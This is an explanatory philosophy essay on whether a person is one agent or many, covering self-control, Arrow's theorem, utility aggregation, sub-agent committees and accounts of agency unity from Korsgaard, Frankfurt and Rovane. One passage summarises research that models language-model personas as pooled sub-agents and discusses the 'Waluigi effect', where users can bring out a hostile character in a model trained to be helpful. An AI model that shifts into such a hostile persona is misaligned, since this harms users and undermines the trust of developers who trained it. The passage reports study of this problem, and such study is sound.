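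In the main version of the model, the two kinds of self together behave exactly like a single decision-maker who weighs the benefits of each action against the cost of self-control. Fudenberg and Levine find it helpful to talk about several selves, but write that the model works equally well for a single self whose behaviour results from two interacting subsystems.

### Two systems in the brain or one value signal?

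Shefrin and Thaler suggested in 1988 that the planner might be the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and the doer the limbic system, an older group of structures involved in emotion. In 2004 the psychologist Samuel McClure and his colleagues found a similar division when they scanned students choosing between a smaller gift voucher soon and a larger one later. The ventral striatum and some other regions involved in reward were more active when one of the vouchers was available that day. Parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex were active whatever the delays, and when they were relatively more active than the reward regions, the students tended to choose the later voucher.

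Kable and Glimcher disputed this interpretation in 2007. People usually value an immediate reward more than a delayed one, so the reward regions might have been responding to value and not to immediacy. To test this, they gave people a choice between $20 immediately and a larger sum after a delay of up to six months. Because the immediate offer was always the same, a system that responded only to immediate rewards should have responded about equally each time. Instead, activity in the ventral striatum and two of the other regions rose and fell with how much the delayed sum was worth to each person, judging by their choices. As the delay grew, this activity dropped more steeply in impatient people than in patient ones.

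Later findings are mixed. In *What Do I Want and When Do I Want It* (2013), reward regions were more active when people saw choices being made for themselves and one of the options was payable "today". In *Delay discounting without decision-making* (2015), people only classified rewards and did not choose between them. Activity in the reward regions did not differ between delays of 10 and 100 days, which fits McClure's idea that immediacy is special. But people may not have paid attention to the difference because they had nothing to decide.

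*Pubertal testosterone correlates with adolescent impatience and dorsal striatal activity* (2019), by contrast, found that part of the ventral striatum was more active when adolescents chose the larger, later reward. This is easier to explain if the region registers value than if it is an impatient doer, since these adolescents usually preferred the sooner reward and probably waited only when the later one seemed especially good.

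Researchers now often describe the process in stages, with some brain regions estimating each option's value and others comparing those values. But *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes*, a 2012 review, found no agreement about what each region contributes. *Prefrontal-Striatal Mechanisms of Behavioral Impulsivity During Consumption of Delayed Real Liquid Rewards* (2021) still associates the ventral striatum with impulsive choices and the prefrontal cortex with self-controlled ones. Kable and Glimcher's result is hard to reconcile with a doer that ignores the future altogether, but it is consistent with a single measure of value that gives immediate rewards a bonus.

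Even if McClure was right, the two brain systems might be only components, not agents with beliefs about where to buy cigarettes.

### In what sense are interests agents?

Ainslie wondered whether ordinary people are really "populations of interests rather than something more solid". He uses "interest" to mean roughly the set of tendencies that a particular reward has built up in a person. The writer's interest in drinking survives because it is sometimes strong enough to get him a drink. His interest in working also prevails sometimes, for example when he leaves the house without any money, so it survives too.

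Interests have something like aims, and they can look clever. Schelling noticed that the supposedly weak flesh is often as ingenious as the spirit that tries to control it. A man who has resolved to smoke only after dinner will think of reasons to count a sandwich as dinner when he wants a cigarette. But he uses the same intelligence and memories to invent the rule and to get round it.

An agent also needs its own view of the world, and Ainslie's interests don't seem to have one. This is why it is so hard to hide cigarettes from oneself. Two opponents could keep secrets from each other, but a smoker at midnight knows everything he knew at nine. He remembers why he threw the cigarettes away, but now cares less about that reason.

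The bargain is also partly a metaphor. The writer tonight can't negotiate with the writer ten days from now, and the later one can't take revenge on the earlier one for drinking, because only the later one is left to punish. In Ainslie's theory, a person's prediction of his own later choices takes the place of the promises and retaliation used between people.

It is also hard to say how many parties the bargain has. The writer might contain two, one for each reward, or a new one at every moment, since the values of the rewards are always changing. Economists who use models with one self per period have to choose the length of a period, and nothing about the person determines whether it should be a day or an hour. Schelling describes a man who makes himself get up by threatening to skip a baseball game on television if he doesn't. One self can't get out of bed, another is strong enough to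 miss the game, and a third set the rule the night before. Schelling adds that "they" are all the same person.

### One agent who changes her mind

A woman knows that she gets sleepy after midnight and then overestimates how well she can drive. She gives her car keys to a friend at ten o'clock and tells him not to return them, however much she argues. Her preferences change predictably, and she acts in advance to frustrate the later ones. We don't need to suppose that she contains a second self to explain this.

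We also can't infer from the writer's choices that he is made up of several agents. Suppose he is a single agent who always ranks rewards by Ainslie's formula. Ten days ahead he will plan to work, but in the last twelve hours he will want to drink. If he can foresee this, he may lock the drink away or adopt a rule. A series of agents would do exactly the same things if each discounted rewards from its own moment and knew what the earlier ones knew.

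A person can want fewer options without being divided into competing interests. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer described a single person with preferences about menus as well as meals. She would rather go to a restaurant that serves only salad than to one that also serves cake, because she finds it tiring to resist the cake. Her preferences needn't change between booking the table and eating.

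Someone who believes in several selves could reply that the smoker does more than change his mind. At night he wants to smoke and thinks his earlier vow was foolish, and in the morning he is disgusted with what he did. He seems to have two sets of values, with nothing to settle which is really his. Schelling warns that we may not be impartial judges if we side with the self that wants to live longer. He says he wrote about people who can't get out of bed only when he was awake himself, so nobody spoke for the self that would rather stay in bed.

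This is a reason to think that the smoker's values don't fit together well over time, and perhaps that he is a less successful agent than someone who keeps his resolutions. It isn't a reason to think there are two of him. People also come to despise opinions they held twenty years ago, and we usually say that they have changed.

If one agent and several would make the same choices, the choices can't prove that there is only one agent either, and the question of when several agents who act together should count as one is separate. But the single-agent reading is simpler. It uses the one set of memories and beliefs the smoker has anyway, and adds only that he values cigarettes differently at different times, which even Descartes could accept.

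## When do several sub-agents behave as one agent?

Decision theorists test whether something behaves like a single agent by looking only at its preferences. The preferences must be complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They must also be transitive, so that if it prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, it prefers tea to milk. Anything that passes this test, at least for a finite number of options, behaves as if it gave each option a score, called its utility, and chose the option with the highest score.

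A family or a company can pass the test, and so could a person made of sub-agents. Whether they pass depends on their aggregation rule, which turns several sets of preferences into one. Ainslie's interests mostly take turns, but suppose that a person's sub-agents all influence decisions at once.

### A vote that goes round in circles

Anna is choosing between Athens, Berlin and Copenhagen for a holiday, and she has three sub-agents who decide by majority vote. The sun-lover ranks the cities Athens, Berlin, Copenhagen (ABC). The music-lover ranks them Berlin, Copenhagen, Athens (BCA), and the swimmer ranks them Copenhagen, Athens, Berlin (CAB).

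The sun-lover and the swimmer outvote the music-lover and choose Athens over Berlin. The sun-lover and the music-lover choose Berlin over Copenhagen. But the music-lover and the swimmer choose Copenhagen over Athens. Each sub-agent has transitive preferences, but Anna prefers Athens to Berlin, Berlin to Copenhagen and Copenhagen to Athens.

A travel agent could make money from this with what philosophers call a money pump. If Anna has a ticket to Athens, he can offer to swap it for a ticket to Copenhagen for a €10 fee, and two of her three sub-agents will accept. He can then charge her €10 to swap Copenhagen for Berlin, and another €10 to swap Berlin for Athens. Anna then has the ticket she started with and €30 less, and he can begin again.

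A real Anna would probably notice what was happening and stop. But she would still have no good way to choose, because whichever city she picked, she would prefer another. Voting on two cities at a time and keeping the winner doesn't help, because the result then depends on the order of the votes, as Vienneau (2010) points out in *Faustian Agents*. If Anna starts with Athens against Berlin, Athens wins and then loses to Copenhagen. The city she leaves until last always wins, so a sub-agent that controlled the order could get the city it wanted.

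Circular preferences can also arise without sub-agents. Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem*, imagines an engineer comparing designs by weight, cost, and power-to-weight ratio. Three of the designs rank *a*, *b*, *d* by weight; *b*, *d*, *a* by power-to-weight ratio; and *d*, *a*, *b* by cost. If she preferred whichever design did better on two of the three criteria, she would prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *d*, and *d* to *a*, even though her criteria are not agents.

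### Arrow's theorem inside one person

Anna might look for a better rule than majority voting. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options and at least two rankings to combine, no rule meets all of these conditions:

1. It works for every possible combination of rankings.
2. The combined ranking is complete and transitive.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the combined ranking.
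4. How the combined ranking orders two options depends only on how each member orders those two.
5. No member is a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied Arrow's theorem to a single person in a chapter of *The Multiple Self* (1986), a collection edited by the philosopher Jon Elster. The chapter's title refers to Goethe's Faust, who complains that two souls live in his breast. The theorem applies to as few as two souls, as long as they have at least three options to rank. According to Vienneau, Krause later used "character" to mean the way a person chooses when her rankings conflict, and allowed the rankings to change with experience.

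Some of the conditions are less compelling for a person than for a country. A dictator is unjust to citizens, but it isn't obviously unjust for one part of Anna always to win, and Plato thought reason ought to rule the soul. Still, Anna's life would be odd if one part always won, since she would take the sunniest holiday even if it was only slightly sunnier and had no music or sea. The fourth condition also leaves out how much each sub-agent cares. This may be hard to compare between citizens, but a single person may be able to judge it within herself.

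The philosopher Susan Hurley argued, more basically, that Arrow's conditions don't fit one person's values, because how good an option is depends on its other features. Arrow's first condition requires a rule that would still work if the same options were ranked differently. Voters can change their minds about the same two cities, but if one design is lighter than another, the criterion of weight can't start to rank the heavier one higher. This is a good reason to doubt that the theorem applies to the engineer's criteria, but a weaker reason to doubt that it applies to sub-agents with minds of their own, who could change their opinions as voters do.

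Perhaps Anna's parts don't have opinions about everything. Binder (2014), in *Plural identities and preference formation*, considers people whose identities rank only some of the options. Suppose a woman is choosing among four jobs. As a doctor, she prefers the first to the second and the third to the fourth. As a mother, she prefers the second to the third and the fourth to the first. Neither identity compares any other pair. If each identity decides when the other has no opinion, which seems reasonable, she prefers each job to the next and the fourth to the first, so her preferences are circular.

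Binder also notes that the circle can't arise if, whenever one of the woman's identities prefers X to Y and one prefers Y to Z, at least one prefers X to Z. She can then prefer an option whenever some identity favours it and none objects. This makes her preferences transitive, though possibly incomplete, without giving one identity all the power. So whether her identities can act together depends on what they want as well as on the rule for combining them.

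### Sensible members with an inconsistent opinion

Agents need consistent beliefs as well as consistent preferences, and majority voting can fail to produce either. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who discuss the problem in *Group Agency* (2011), show this with three people voting on two claims, *p* and *q*, and on whether both are true. Suppose a college promotes lecturers only if they are good at both teaching and research, and three colleagues are judging one lecturer.

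| | Good teacher (*p*) | Good researcher (*q*) | Good at both (*p* and *q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boyd | Yes | No | No |
| Cole | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each colleague is consistent, but by majority vote they hold that the lecturer is good at teaching, good at research and not good at both. List and Pettit proved that, roughly, no voting rule that treats all members alike and all claims alike can guarantee the group a complete and consistent set of opinions, whatever consistent opinions its members have.

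They think groups can still be agents, and that a group becomes one when it has aims and a view of the world, acts on them, and corrects itself when its opinions conflict. The panel could vote only on teaching and research and accept whatever follows, which would mean promoting the lecturer. Or it could vote on everything, notice the contradiction, and discuss which answer to give up.

Either way, the group will sometimes hold an opinion that most, or even all, of its members reject. If the college also required good administration, and each colleague thought the lecturer failed a different one of the three requirements, a majority would still think the lecturer met each one. A panel that voted on each requirement and drew its conclusion from the results would promote someone whom every member thought unqualified. This is why List and Pettit think we can't always find out whether a group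 believes a claim by asking its members whether they believe it.

People correct themselves in much the same way when they notice that two of their beliefs conflict. On Davidson's account, the self-deceiving Martin is like a panel that takes both votes and never compares the results. But he can act as one agent in the rest of his life, so this kind of unity can fail on one subject without failing on others.

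### Adding up what the parts want

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under two assumptions, a group must behave like one agent whose score, or utility, for each option is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The options can be gambles as well as certain outcomes. The first assumption is that each member, and the group as a whole, maximises expected utility, which is the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. The second is that the group respects unanimity. If every member is indifferent between two options, so is the group, and if some members prefer one option and none prefers the other, the group prefers the first.

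The proof is easier to follow in three steps:

1. If two gambles have the same expected utility for each member, every member is indifferent between them, so the group must be too. The group's utility therefore depends only on the members' utilities.
2. A fifty-fifty gamble between two options is worth exactly halfway between them to each member. Since the group also maximises expected utility, it must be worth exactly halfway between them to the group.
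3. The same holds for any other odds. Only a weighted sum, possibly with a constant added, always fits this pattern.

Anna can use such a sum to choose a holiday. Suppose her sub-agents' utilities are as follows and each has the same weight.

| | Athens | Berlin | Copenhagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun-lover | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Music-lover | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Swimmer | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 12 | 19 | 15 |

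The three sub-agents still rank the cities as before, but Anna now prefers Berlin to Copenhagen and Copenhagen to Athens. The sun-lover and the swimmer form a majority for Athens over Berlin, but they care very little about that choice, while the music-lover cares a great deal. The travel agent can no longer charge her for a series of exchanges that brings her back to the city she started with, because every exchange she pays for has to increase the total. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the sum because the sum uses the strength of each preference, which his fourth condition excludes.

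The American economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the idea that a group should maximise expected utility. He argued that tossing a coin can be fairer than simply giving one of two equally deserving people what they both want. If the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, the toss can never be better than both of its possible outcomes. This objection is serious if the members are people, but it is harder to believe that a sub-agent such as Anna's swimmer has a right to a fair chance.

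The theorem also assumes the sub-agents agree about the probabilities. Suppose part of a woman wants to drink and part wants to stay sober, and a friend invites her to a party. The drinking part is sure there will be wine, and the sober part is sure there won't be, so both want to go. If going would gain each part one unit if it is right and lose it one if it is wrong, the total is zero whether or not there is wine. An equally weighted sum gives her no reason to go, even though both parts want to.

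Sub-agents with the same beliefs don't have this problem, but they are harder to tell apart from one agent with several desires, as in the case of Schelling's smoker.

### When every part has a veto

If sub-agents have no way to compare how much they care, they could agree to change things only if nobody objects. Weakening Arrow's conditions can lead to something similar. Binder cites a 1969 result by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who kept the other conditions but required only strict preference, not indifference, to be transitive. These conditions produce an oligarchy, a set of members who get their way when they all agree and who can each stop the group from preferring an option they like less.

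*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a committee choosing a pizza. One member likes pepperoni, the other likes mushrooms, and both have to approve any exchange. They will exchange plain cheese for either topping, and either topping for a pizza with both. But they won't exchange a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse.

The committee isn't indifferent between the two toppings. An indifferent person would swap pepperoni for mushroom if offered a small bonus, such as a free olive, but the committee would refuse because the pepperoni-lover would still object. The committee's preferences are therefore incomplete, and it fails the decision theorist's test.

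Failing the test in this way doesn't expose the committee to a money pump. The committee accepts an exchange only if no member ends up worse off, so no series of exchanges can leave it with something that every member likes less than what it started with.

But the committee escapes only because it keeps what it has whenever its members disagree. Suppose someone were willing to swap between any two options she couldn't rank. She might exchange a large pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, and then the mushroom one for a small pepperoni. She can't rank mushroom against either of the others, so neither exchange seems wrong to her, but she ends up with a smaller pepperoni pizza than she started with. The committee would have refused the first exchange.

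Wentworth shows that a committee like this can represent any non-circular preferences over a finite number of options. He places each option along several dimensions, one for each member, so that the committee prefers one option to another only when it is higher on all of them. The pizza preferences need two members, and more complicated preferences may need more.

He suggested that people often behave like such a committee, because what they want depends on what they already have or how they got there. This may well describe their behaviour correctly, but being able to represent a person as a committee doesn't show that she has parts. For example, a student who can't decide between law and playing the clarinet may still be undecided when the law firm offers slightly more money. We could represent her as a lawyer and a clarinettist with a veto each, but she could just as easily be one person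 who finds the two careers hard to compare.

### Trading vetoes

Vetoes can also stop a committee from making exchanges that would benefit everyone in the long run. Wentworth changed his mind about incomplete preferences after the AI researcher Nate Soares made this argument to him. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) explains it with two people, John and David, who share their pizzas and rate the toppings like this:

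| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. Suppose on half their evenings they have mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, and on the other half they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. They refuse every offer, so John averages 1.5 and David averages 2.

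John and David could do better if each gave up a veto. If they accept both kinds of offer, they eat anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half. John's average rises to 2 and David's to 2.5. Together they now prefer pepperoni to anchovy and anchovy to mushroom, which is a complete and transitive ranking.

The agreement has to suit the offers they expect. If they started with anchovy on three evenings out of four, always giving way would lower David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. But he could agree to give way on only a third of those evenings, chosen at random. They would then eat anchovy as often as before, pepperoni would replace mushroom the rest of the time, and both would gain.

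So a veto committee doesn't throw anything away, but it may miss an improvement that its members could have agreed on. *Why Not Subagents?* concludes that sub-agents have an incentive to make contracts that turn them into a single utility maximiser. The argument assumes that John and David expect the same offers, and the paper presents it as an intuitive sketch that still needs a rigorous proof.

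It also matters whether the sub-agents can keep such a contract. On an evening that starts with mushroom, John has to accept anchovy, which he likes less, and he will be tempted to use his old veto. Two people can hold each other to a signed agreement, but sub-agents would need another way to enforce theirs, and Ainslie's personal rules may be the nearest thing a person has.

### Sub-agents as probabilities

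Harsanyi's theorem describes a group's choices but doesn't require each member to benefit from belonging to the group. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, ask when every member would benefit. They represent an agent as a set of probabilities, one for each possible outcome. The agent tends to bring about outcomes to which it gives high probabilities, so the probabilities describe both what it expects and what it wants. Its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of that outcome's probability. An outcome with a probability of 1 has a utility of zero, and utility falls below zero as the probability decreases.

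Logarithmic pooling combines several agents into one. For two equally weighted agents, this means multiplying their probabilities for each outcome, taking the square root, and rescaling the results to add up to one. This is the same as averaging the agents' utilities and turning the average back into probabilities, so it is closely related to Harsanyi's sum. It also gives each member a kind of veto, because any outcome that a member gives zero probability has zero probability in the pool.

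The smallest case in which every member gains has two members and three outcomes. For example, one part of a man might like the pub and another the gym, but both usually want to stay at home.

| | Home | Pub | Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pub-lover | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Gym-lover | 89.9% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Both, pooled | 97.8% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Each of the two parts has an expected utility of about −0.33 when acting alone, which rises to about −0.20 in the pool. Each gives up most of its chance of a night out, but its favorite outcome becomes more likely and its least favorite remains rare.

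The members can't all gain from pooling when there are only two outcomes. If one part gives staying at home a probability of 60% and the other gives it 90%, the pool gives it about 79%. The part that started at 60% gains, because it now gets its favourite more often, but the other part loses. If the two parts have different favourites, both lose. Lee and colleagues also prove that members can't all gain if they average their probabilities, however many outcomes there are. Averaging is like choosing one member at random and letting it decide. In the earlier example with the pub and the gym, averaging would send the man to each about 5% of the time, and both parts would fall to about −0.56.

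With three or more outcomes, it is possible to find members who all gain under logarithmic pooling whatever their weights, as long as no member has all the weight. But some sets of members are so incompatible that at least one member loses, no matter how they are weighted.

The gains depend on the unusual assumption that an agent on its own acts at random according to its probabilities. The pub-lover would rather stay at home, but still goes out about one night in ten. If it could choose its favourite every time, its utility would be about −0.11, which is better than joining the pool. Most decision theorists assume that agents choose what they like best, so these results don't show that ordinary utility maximisers would benefit from merging.

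The picture fits language models better, since they work by giving a probability to each possible next piece of text. Lee and colleagues apply their theory to the "Waluigi effect", named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games. For example, after developers train a model to be helpful, users may find it easier to bring out a hostile character. Lee and colleagues treat such characters as members of a pool. They prove that if the helpful character gains enough weight while the model's overall behaviour hardly changes, either an opposing character must gain weight too or other helpful ones must lose it, because something has to offset the helpful character's added influence.

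They also prove that, at least for small changes, deliberately bringing out the hostile character and then suppressing it reduces the chance of harmful output more than strengthening the helpful one alone. But these results are about a mathematical model. The first result depends heavily on the assumption that overall behaviour hardly changes, although developers often train a model to change its behaviour. Lee and colleagues add that the members needn't correspond to recognisable characters or to particular circuits in a real system.

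### What can behaviour reveal about the parts?

Suppose a man goes to the pub on half of his evenings and stays at home on the rest. In Lee and colleagues' model, he might have two parts that are both indifferent, or one part that is 99% in favour of the pub and another that is 99% in favour of staying at home. Both pairs produce exactly the same behaviour.

Lee and colleagues prove that any agent that gives every outcome some probability can be divided into as many different sub-agents as we like. To divide an agent into two equally weighted parts, we can choose almost anything as the first part and then work out a second part that makes up the difference. If such a division were enough to show that a person has sub-agents, everyone would have as many sub-agents as we chose to divide them into.

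Harsanyi's sum has the same problem. Anna's total of 19 for Berlin could come from three sub-agents, from thirty, or from Anna as a single agent. Even if we knew that she had three, we couldn't infer from her choices how strong their desires were. If we doubled the swimmer's utilities and halved its weight, Anna would choose as before, so we couldn't distinguish an intense desire with little weight from a mild one with more weight.

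Davis (2005), in *Social Identity Strategies in Recent Economics*, complains that economists use the same mathematical function for a person, a group of people and one of a person's several selves. We can't tell from the function how many individuals it describes. Davis thinks this leaves economists unable to say what their theories are about. It also means that passing the decision theorist's test can't show that there is only one agent inside Anna. For some purposes this hardly matters, since a travel agent who wants to sell her a ticket needs to know only what she will buy.

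Failing the test can't show that there are several sub-agents, because one engineer with three criteria can have circular preferences and one student can have incomplete ones. But if Anna has sub-agents with conflicting aims and still chooses consistently across many different holidays, they must have some way of settling their disagreements, and it can't be a simple majority vote that produces circular preferences. We can't tell from her consistency whether she must also regard her choices as her own, as the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard's account of unity requires.

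To find sub-agents, we would need evidence about how the choices come about, like the evidence from the touch tests on the split-brain patient TJ. Wentworth imagines a future scan of all the connections in a human brain, from which a computer could work out what the person wants. He bets that the computer would be closer to the truth if it found several systems, each pursuing its own aims and negotiating with the others, than if it found just one.

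## What makes a person one agent?

The decision theorist's test covers only what someone chooses, so we can't use it to determine whether there is one chooser. Some philosophers focus instead on the act of choosing. They hold that a person becomes one agent by making up her mind, so she doesn't need an indivisible soul to be one.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit prompted much of this discussion. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that a person consists only of a brain, a body and a series of connected physical and mental events. He compared a person to a nation, which is nothing more than its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory. On this view, called reductionism, there is no "Cartesian Ego", a separate thing that has all of a person's experiences.

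Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, had already pointed out that the connections between an earlier and a later person come in degrees. A man who robbed a shop at twenty may, at seventy, have few memories and hardly any aims left from that time. We might then think of the young man and the old man as two successive selves, and doubt that the older one deserves punishment for the robbery. Parfit found reductionism a relief. He wrote that his life had once seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, and that the walls disappeared when he changed his view.

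### One body and one chooser

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), Korsgaard argues that even if Parfit is right about what a person consists of, we have practical reasons to regard ourselves as single agents.

One reason is that each of us has a single body. Korsgaard mentions a split-brain patient who tried to hug his wife with one hand while shoving her away with the other. Korsgaard thinks the hemispheres of such a patient have no deeper connection than two married people who share a home. But if each hemisphere directs the limbs separately, neither achieves its aim, so they have to come to an agreement. The same goes for anyone's conflicting motives, because "you have only one body with which to act".

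Korsgaard's other reason comes from what it is like to deliberate. Suppose Nina wants to take a job abroad but also wants to stay near her mother. She looks for reasons to act on one desire or the other, rather than just waiting to see which wins, as if she were something over and above both desires that chooses between them. Korsgaard allows that the stronger desire may in fact simply win, but she argues that Nina can't think of it that way while she is making up her mind.

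This unity also extends over time, since a career or a friendship takes years. If a new agent occupied Nina's body every morning, none of them could have a career unless the others cooperated. Korsgaard adds that Nina can hardly say what she wants today without mentioning plans for the future, so the idea of a self that exists only in the present has no clear content. Korsgaard says that you are one person "because you have one life to lead", which reverses the usual view that we lead one life because we are one person.

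She therefore prefers to compare a person to a state. A nation is a group of people with a shared history, but it becomes a state only when its citizens adopt a way of settling disputes and making decisions together.

### When a part acts, has the person acted?

Korsgaard developed this comparison in *Self-Constitution* (2009). Garnett's *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* (2011) illustrates it with a Canadian pundit who demands that Iran stop developing nuclear technology. The pundit speaks only for himself, but if Canada's foreign minister makes the same demand, Canada has made it, because the country's constitution gives the minister the role of speaking for it.

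Korsgaard thinks a person also has a kind of constitution. A desire proposes an action, and reason decides whether to accept the proposal. If a desire bypasses reason and moves the body directly, something has happened in the person, but the person has not acted. Korsgaard (2008), in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, contrasts this with Hume's picture, in which reason and passion fight for control. If they only fought, the result would be no more the person's own action when reason won than when passion won. On Korsgaard's view, Nina identifies with her whole constitution, which includes her desires as well as the reason that rules them.

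Korsgaard also argues that a person needs some general principle to choose between desires. Someone who followed each impulse in turn, without any principle, would have nothing to distinguish her from her impulses and would be "a mere heap" of them.

Garnett replies with an example from Harry Frankfurt. A mother concludes that she has better reasons to give up her child for adoption than to keep it, but she can't bring herself to sign the papers. She hasn't changed her mind about the reasons, and she needn't have any principle about what other mothers should do, or even about what she would do with another child. She simply wants to keep this one. Korsgaard could call this a defective action but still an action, much as a house with a leaking roof is still a house. But the mother's decision seems to express who she is at least as well as signing would have.

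Frankfurt (2005) argues in *Taking Ourselves Seriously* that people can step back from their desires and either accept them as their own or reject them. He calls accepting a desire "identifying" with it. This usually takes no effort, and we seldom notice doing it. On his account, the mother identifies with her desire to keep her child, so when that desire moves her, she is moving herself.

Frankfurt also imagines a man who loves his son and suddenly finds in himself a desire to kill him. The desire is real, but it horrifies him, and he doesn't really want to kill his son. Frankfurt thinks the desire gives him no reason to do it, not even a weak one that his love outweighs. If a desire that someone has rejected moves him anyway, as an unwilling addict's craving does, he acts against his own will.

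Frankfurt calls this a division within the mind, but there is only one agent in it. The murderous desire is more like a muscle spasm, as Frankfurt says, than a second person, because it has no beliefs of its own about where the son is or how to load a gun.

### Agents larger and smaller than a human being

Korsgaard accepts that there are "agents of different sizes", because groups can also organise themselves to act as a unit. She thinks the human body is the basic unit only because of the technology we have. If people moved into a newly made copy of their body every year, as in one of Thomas Nagel's thought experiments, a series of bodies could be one agent.

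In *The Bounds of Agency* (1997), the American philosopher Carol Rovane argued that there is a person wherever there is a commitment to overall rational unity. Someone with this commitment tries to take account of everything she thinks by removing contradictions, ranking her aims and working out what would be best all things considered. She needn't succeed. A man who eats cake against his better judgement still has the commitment, which is why he can criticise himself for eating it.

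Rovane (2014), in *Group Agency and Individualism*, describes how her department at Columbia University redesigned its doctoral programme. She opposed any fixed requirement except a dissertation, while some colleagues wanted examinations in logic or foreign languages. If they had simply voted, people might have voted the same way for different reasons, and the department would have had no reason of its own to give its students. Instead, she recommends that members pool everything they consider relevant and work out together what follows from it. She thinks a department that does this is an agent, and that the thinking she contributes to its deliberations is literally not hers.

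This is hard to accept, because a lawyer can reason from a client's point of view without lending the client part of her mind. Rovane answers that the members of the department are actually carrying out its reasoning, rather than imagining someone else's. But she also says it makes sense for her to take part because she would rather have a department that reasons together than one that merely votes. If that is her own reason, then taking part looks like her own action.

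Rovane thinks one human being can also contain several agents. Her example is a student from a very traditional immigrant family who attends an elite high school in New York. The student may reason from one point of view at home and from another at school. Rovane says it doesn't matter that the two points of view share many beliefs, because separate people do too. Her criterion is whether other people can engage with each point of view separately, for example by arguing with it.

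Still, two people have to find things out separately, whereas the student has to learn only once that her bus is late. A clash between a school trip and a cousin's wedding is a more interesting test. If she thinks only about the trip at school and only about the wedding at home, she may promise to go to both. When someone points this out, she may be embarrassed and feel that she should have considered them together. She would then be one agent who was committed to overall unity but had failed to achieve it. By Rovane's standard, she would count as two agents only if she saw nothing in the clash that she needed to put right, and few students are like that.

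### Who does the unifying?

If an agent exists only once someone has unified it, it is hard to see who could do the unifying. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) quotes Friedrich Nietzsche mocking the idea that people could pull themselves "up into existence by the hair".

Rovane replies that human beings are born with a capacity to deliberate, but not with a unified point of view. A small child acts on whatever impulse is strongest. Later she wants to build a tree house, and has to ask whether she can go swimming now and still finish it before winter. When she first considers two such activities together, she begins to have a point of view from which to decide, and no earlier agent has to create it for her.

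The change needn't happen at any particular moment. Chappell (2010), in *Book Review. Self-Constitution*, compares it to learning to read, since nobody can say exactly which day a child learned. Chappell also points out that Korsgaard is talking about keeping oneself together as much as creating oneself. A giraffe, for example, keeps itself alive by doing what giraffes do, without having had to create itself first.

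Korsgaard's account of the state suggests another answer. Suppose a hundred people want to form a state. Ninety-eight want majority rule, and the other two want a man called Solomon to rule alone. The ninety-eight can't fairly settle this by a vote, because the group disagrees about whether the majority should decide. But Korsgaard, following Kant, holds that once people govern themselves through a constitution with separate offices, it no longer matters that the state had no legitimate way to begin. Similarly, a person's first way of making decisions might come from her parents or temperament and become her own as she uses it.

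These replies show that unity doesn't need an agent to produce it, but not that it can arise where nothing was unified before. The child can weigh swimming against the tree house only if both thoughts are available to the same process of reasoning. So deliberation depends on access unity, and a healthy brain may be enough to provide it.

Frankfurt faces a related difficulty. Suppose the mother's desire to keep her child is her own because she also wants to act on it. We can then ask what makes that second desire her own, and a third desire would only raise the question again. As Peeters explains in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Frankfurt tried to stop this regress with further ideas, including decisive commitment, wholeheartedness and satisfaction. Garnett thinks Korsgaard's principles have the same problem, since someone can step back from a principle and wonder why she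 should follow it. In practice, he says, most of us stop reflecting at some point and act. That seems right, but it means that a desire or principle may count as a person's own only because she hasn't questioned it yet.

### Does having to act as one make someone one?

Two actors sharing a pantomime horse costume have to agree on which way to walk, but they are still two people. Korsgaard would say that they become a single agent while they perform together, since she thinks two people can do that if they communicate well enough. Her answer is consistent, but it implies that one agent can contain other agents. The need to move a single body is therefore a reason to expect coordination, but we can't infer from it how many agents are coordinating.

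The experience of deliberating doesn't settle this either. Elizabeth Schechter argues that a split-brain patient has two thinkers who each take themselves to be the whole human being. If she is right, each would mistakenly deliberate as if it were the only one choosing.

Korsgaard answers the charge that the single chooser might be an illusion by arguing, with Kant, that we can look at ourselves in two ways. When we explain behaviour, we see events and their causes, but when we decide what to do, we have to see ourselves as choosing our actions. Anyone who calls the chooser an illusion assumes that the explanatory view has priority, and she thinks nobody has shown that it does.

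This is a good answer to the question of how Nina should think about the job. She has to decide whatever her desires are, and she would still have to decide if she learned some neuroscience. But the answer doesn't help us work out how many thinkers are in a patient's skull, because what someone has to assume in order to choose doesn't settle what exists.

Korsgaard also says that the unity of consciousness is just another case of the unity of agency. In her view, it consists in our ability to coordinate activities such as looking, listening and remembering. But two people on a tandem can coordinate without sharing any feelings, and someone dozing in a warm bath may feel the heat and hear the rain together with nothing to coordinate. Rovane seems right to distinguish the two kinds of unity, since the department in her example reasons as one agent without having any experiences.

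Unity over time raises a similar problem. Parfit described a young socialist nobleman in Russia who expects to inherit land and plans to give it to the peasants, but also expects to become more conservative with age. So he signs a contract to give the land away. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise not to, even if he later begs her. Korsgaard says he is at war with himself, because he treats his later opinions as obstacles and never asks whether they might be right. She asks why he can't hold himself to his plan if his wife can hold him to it.

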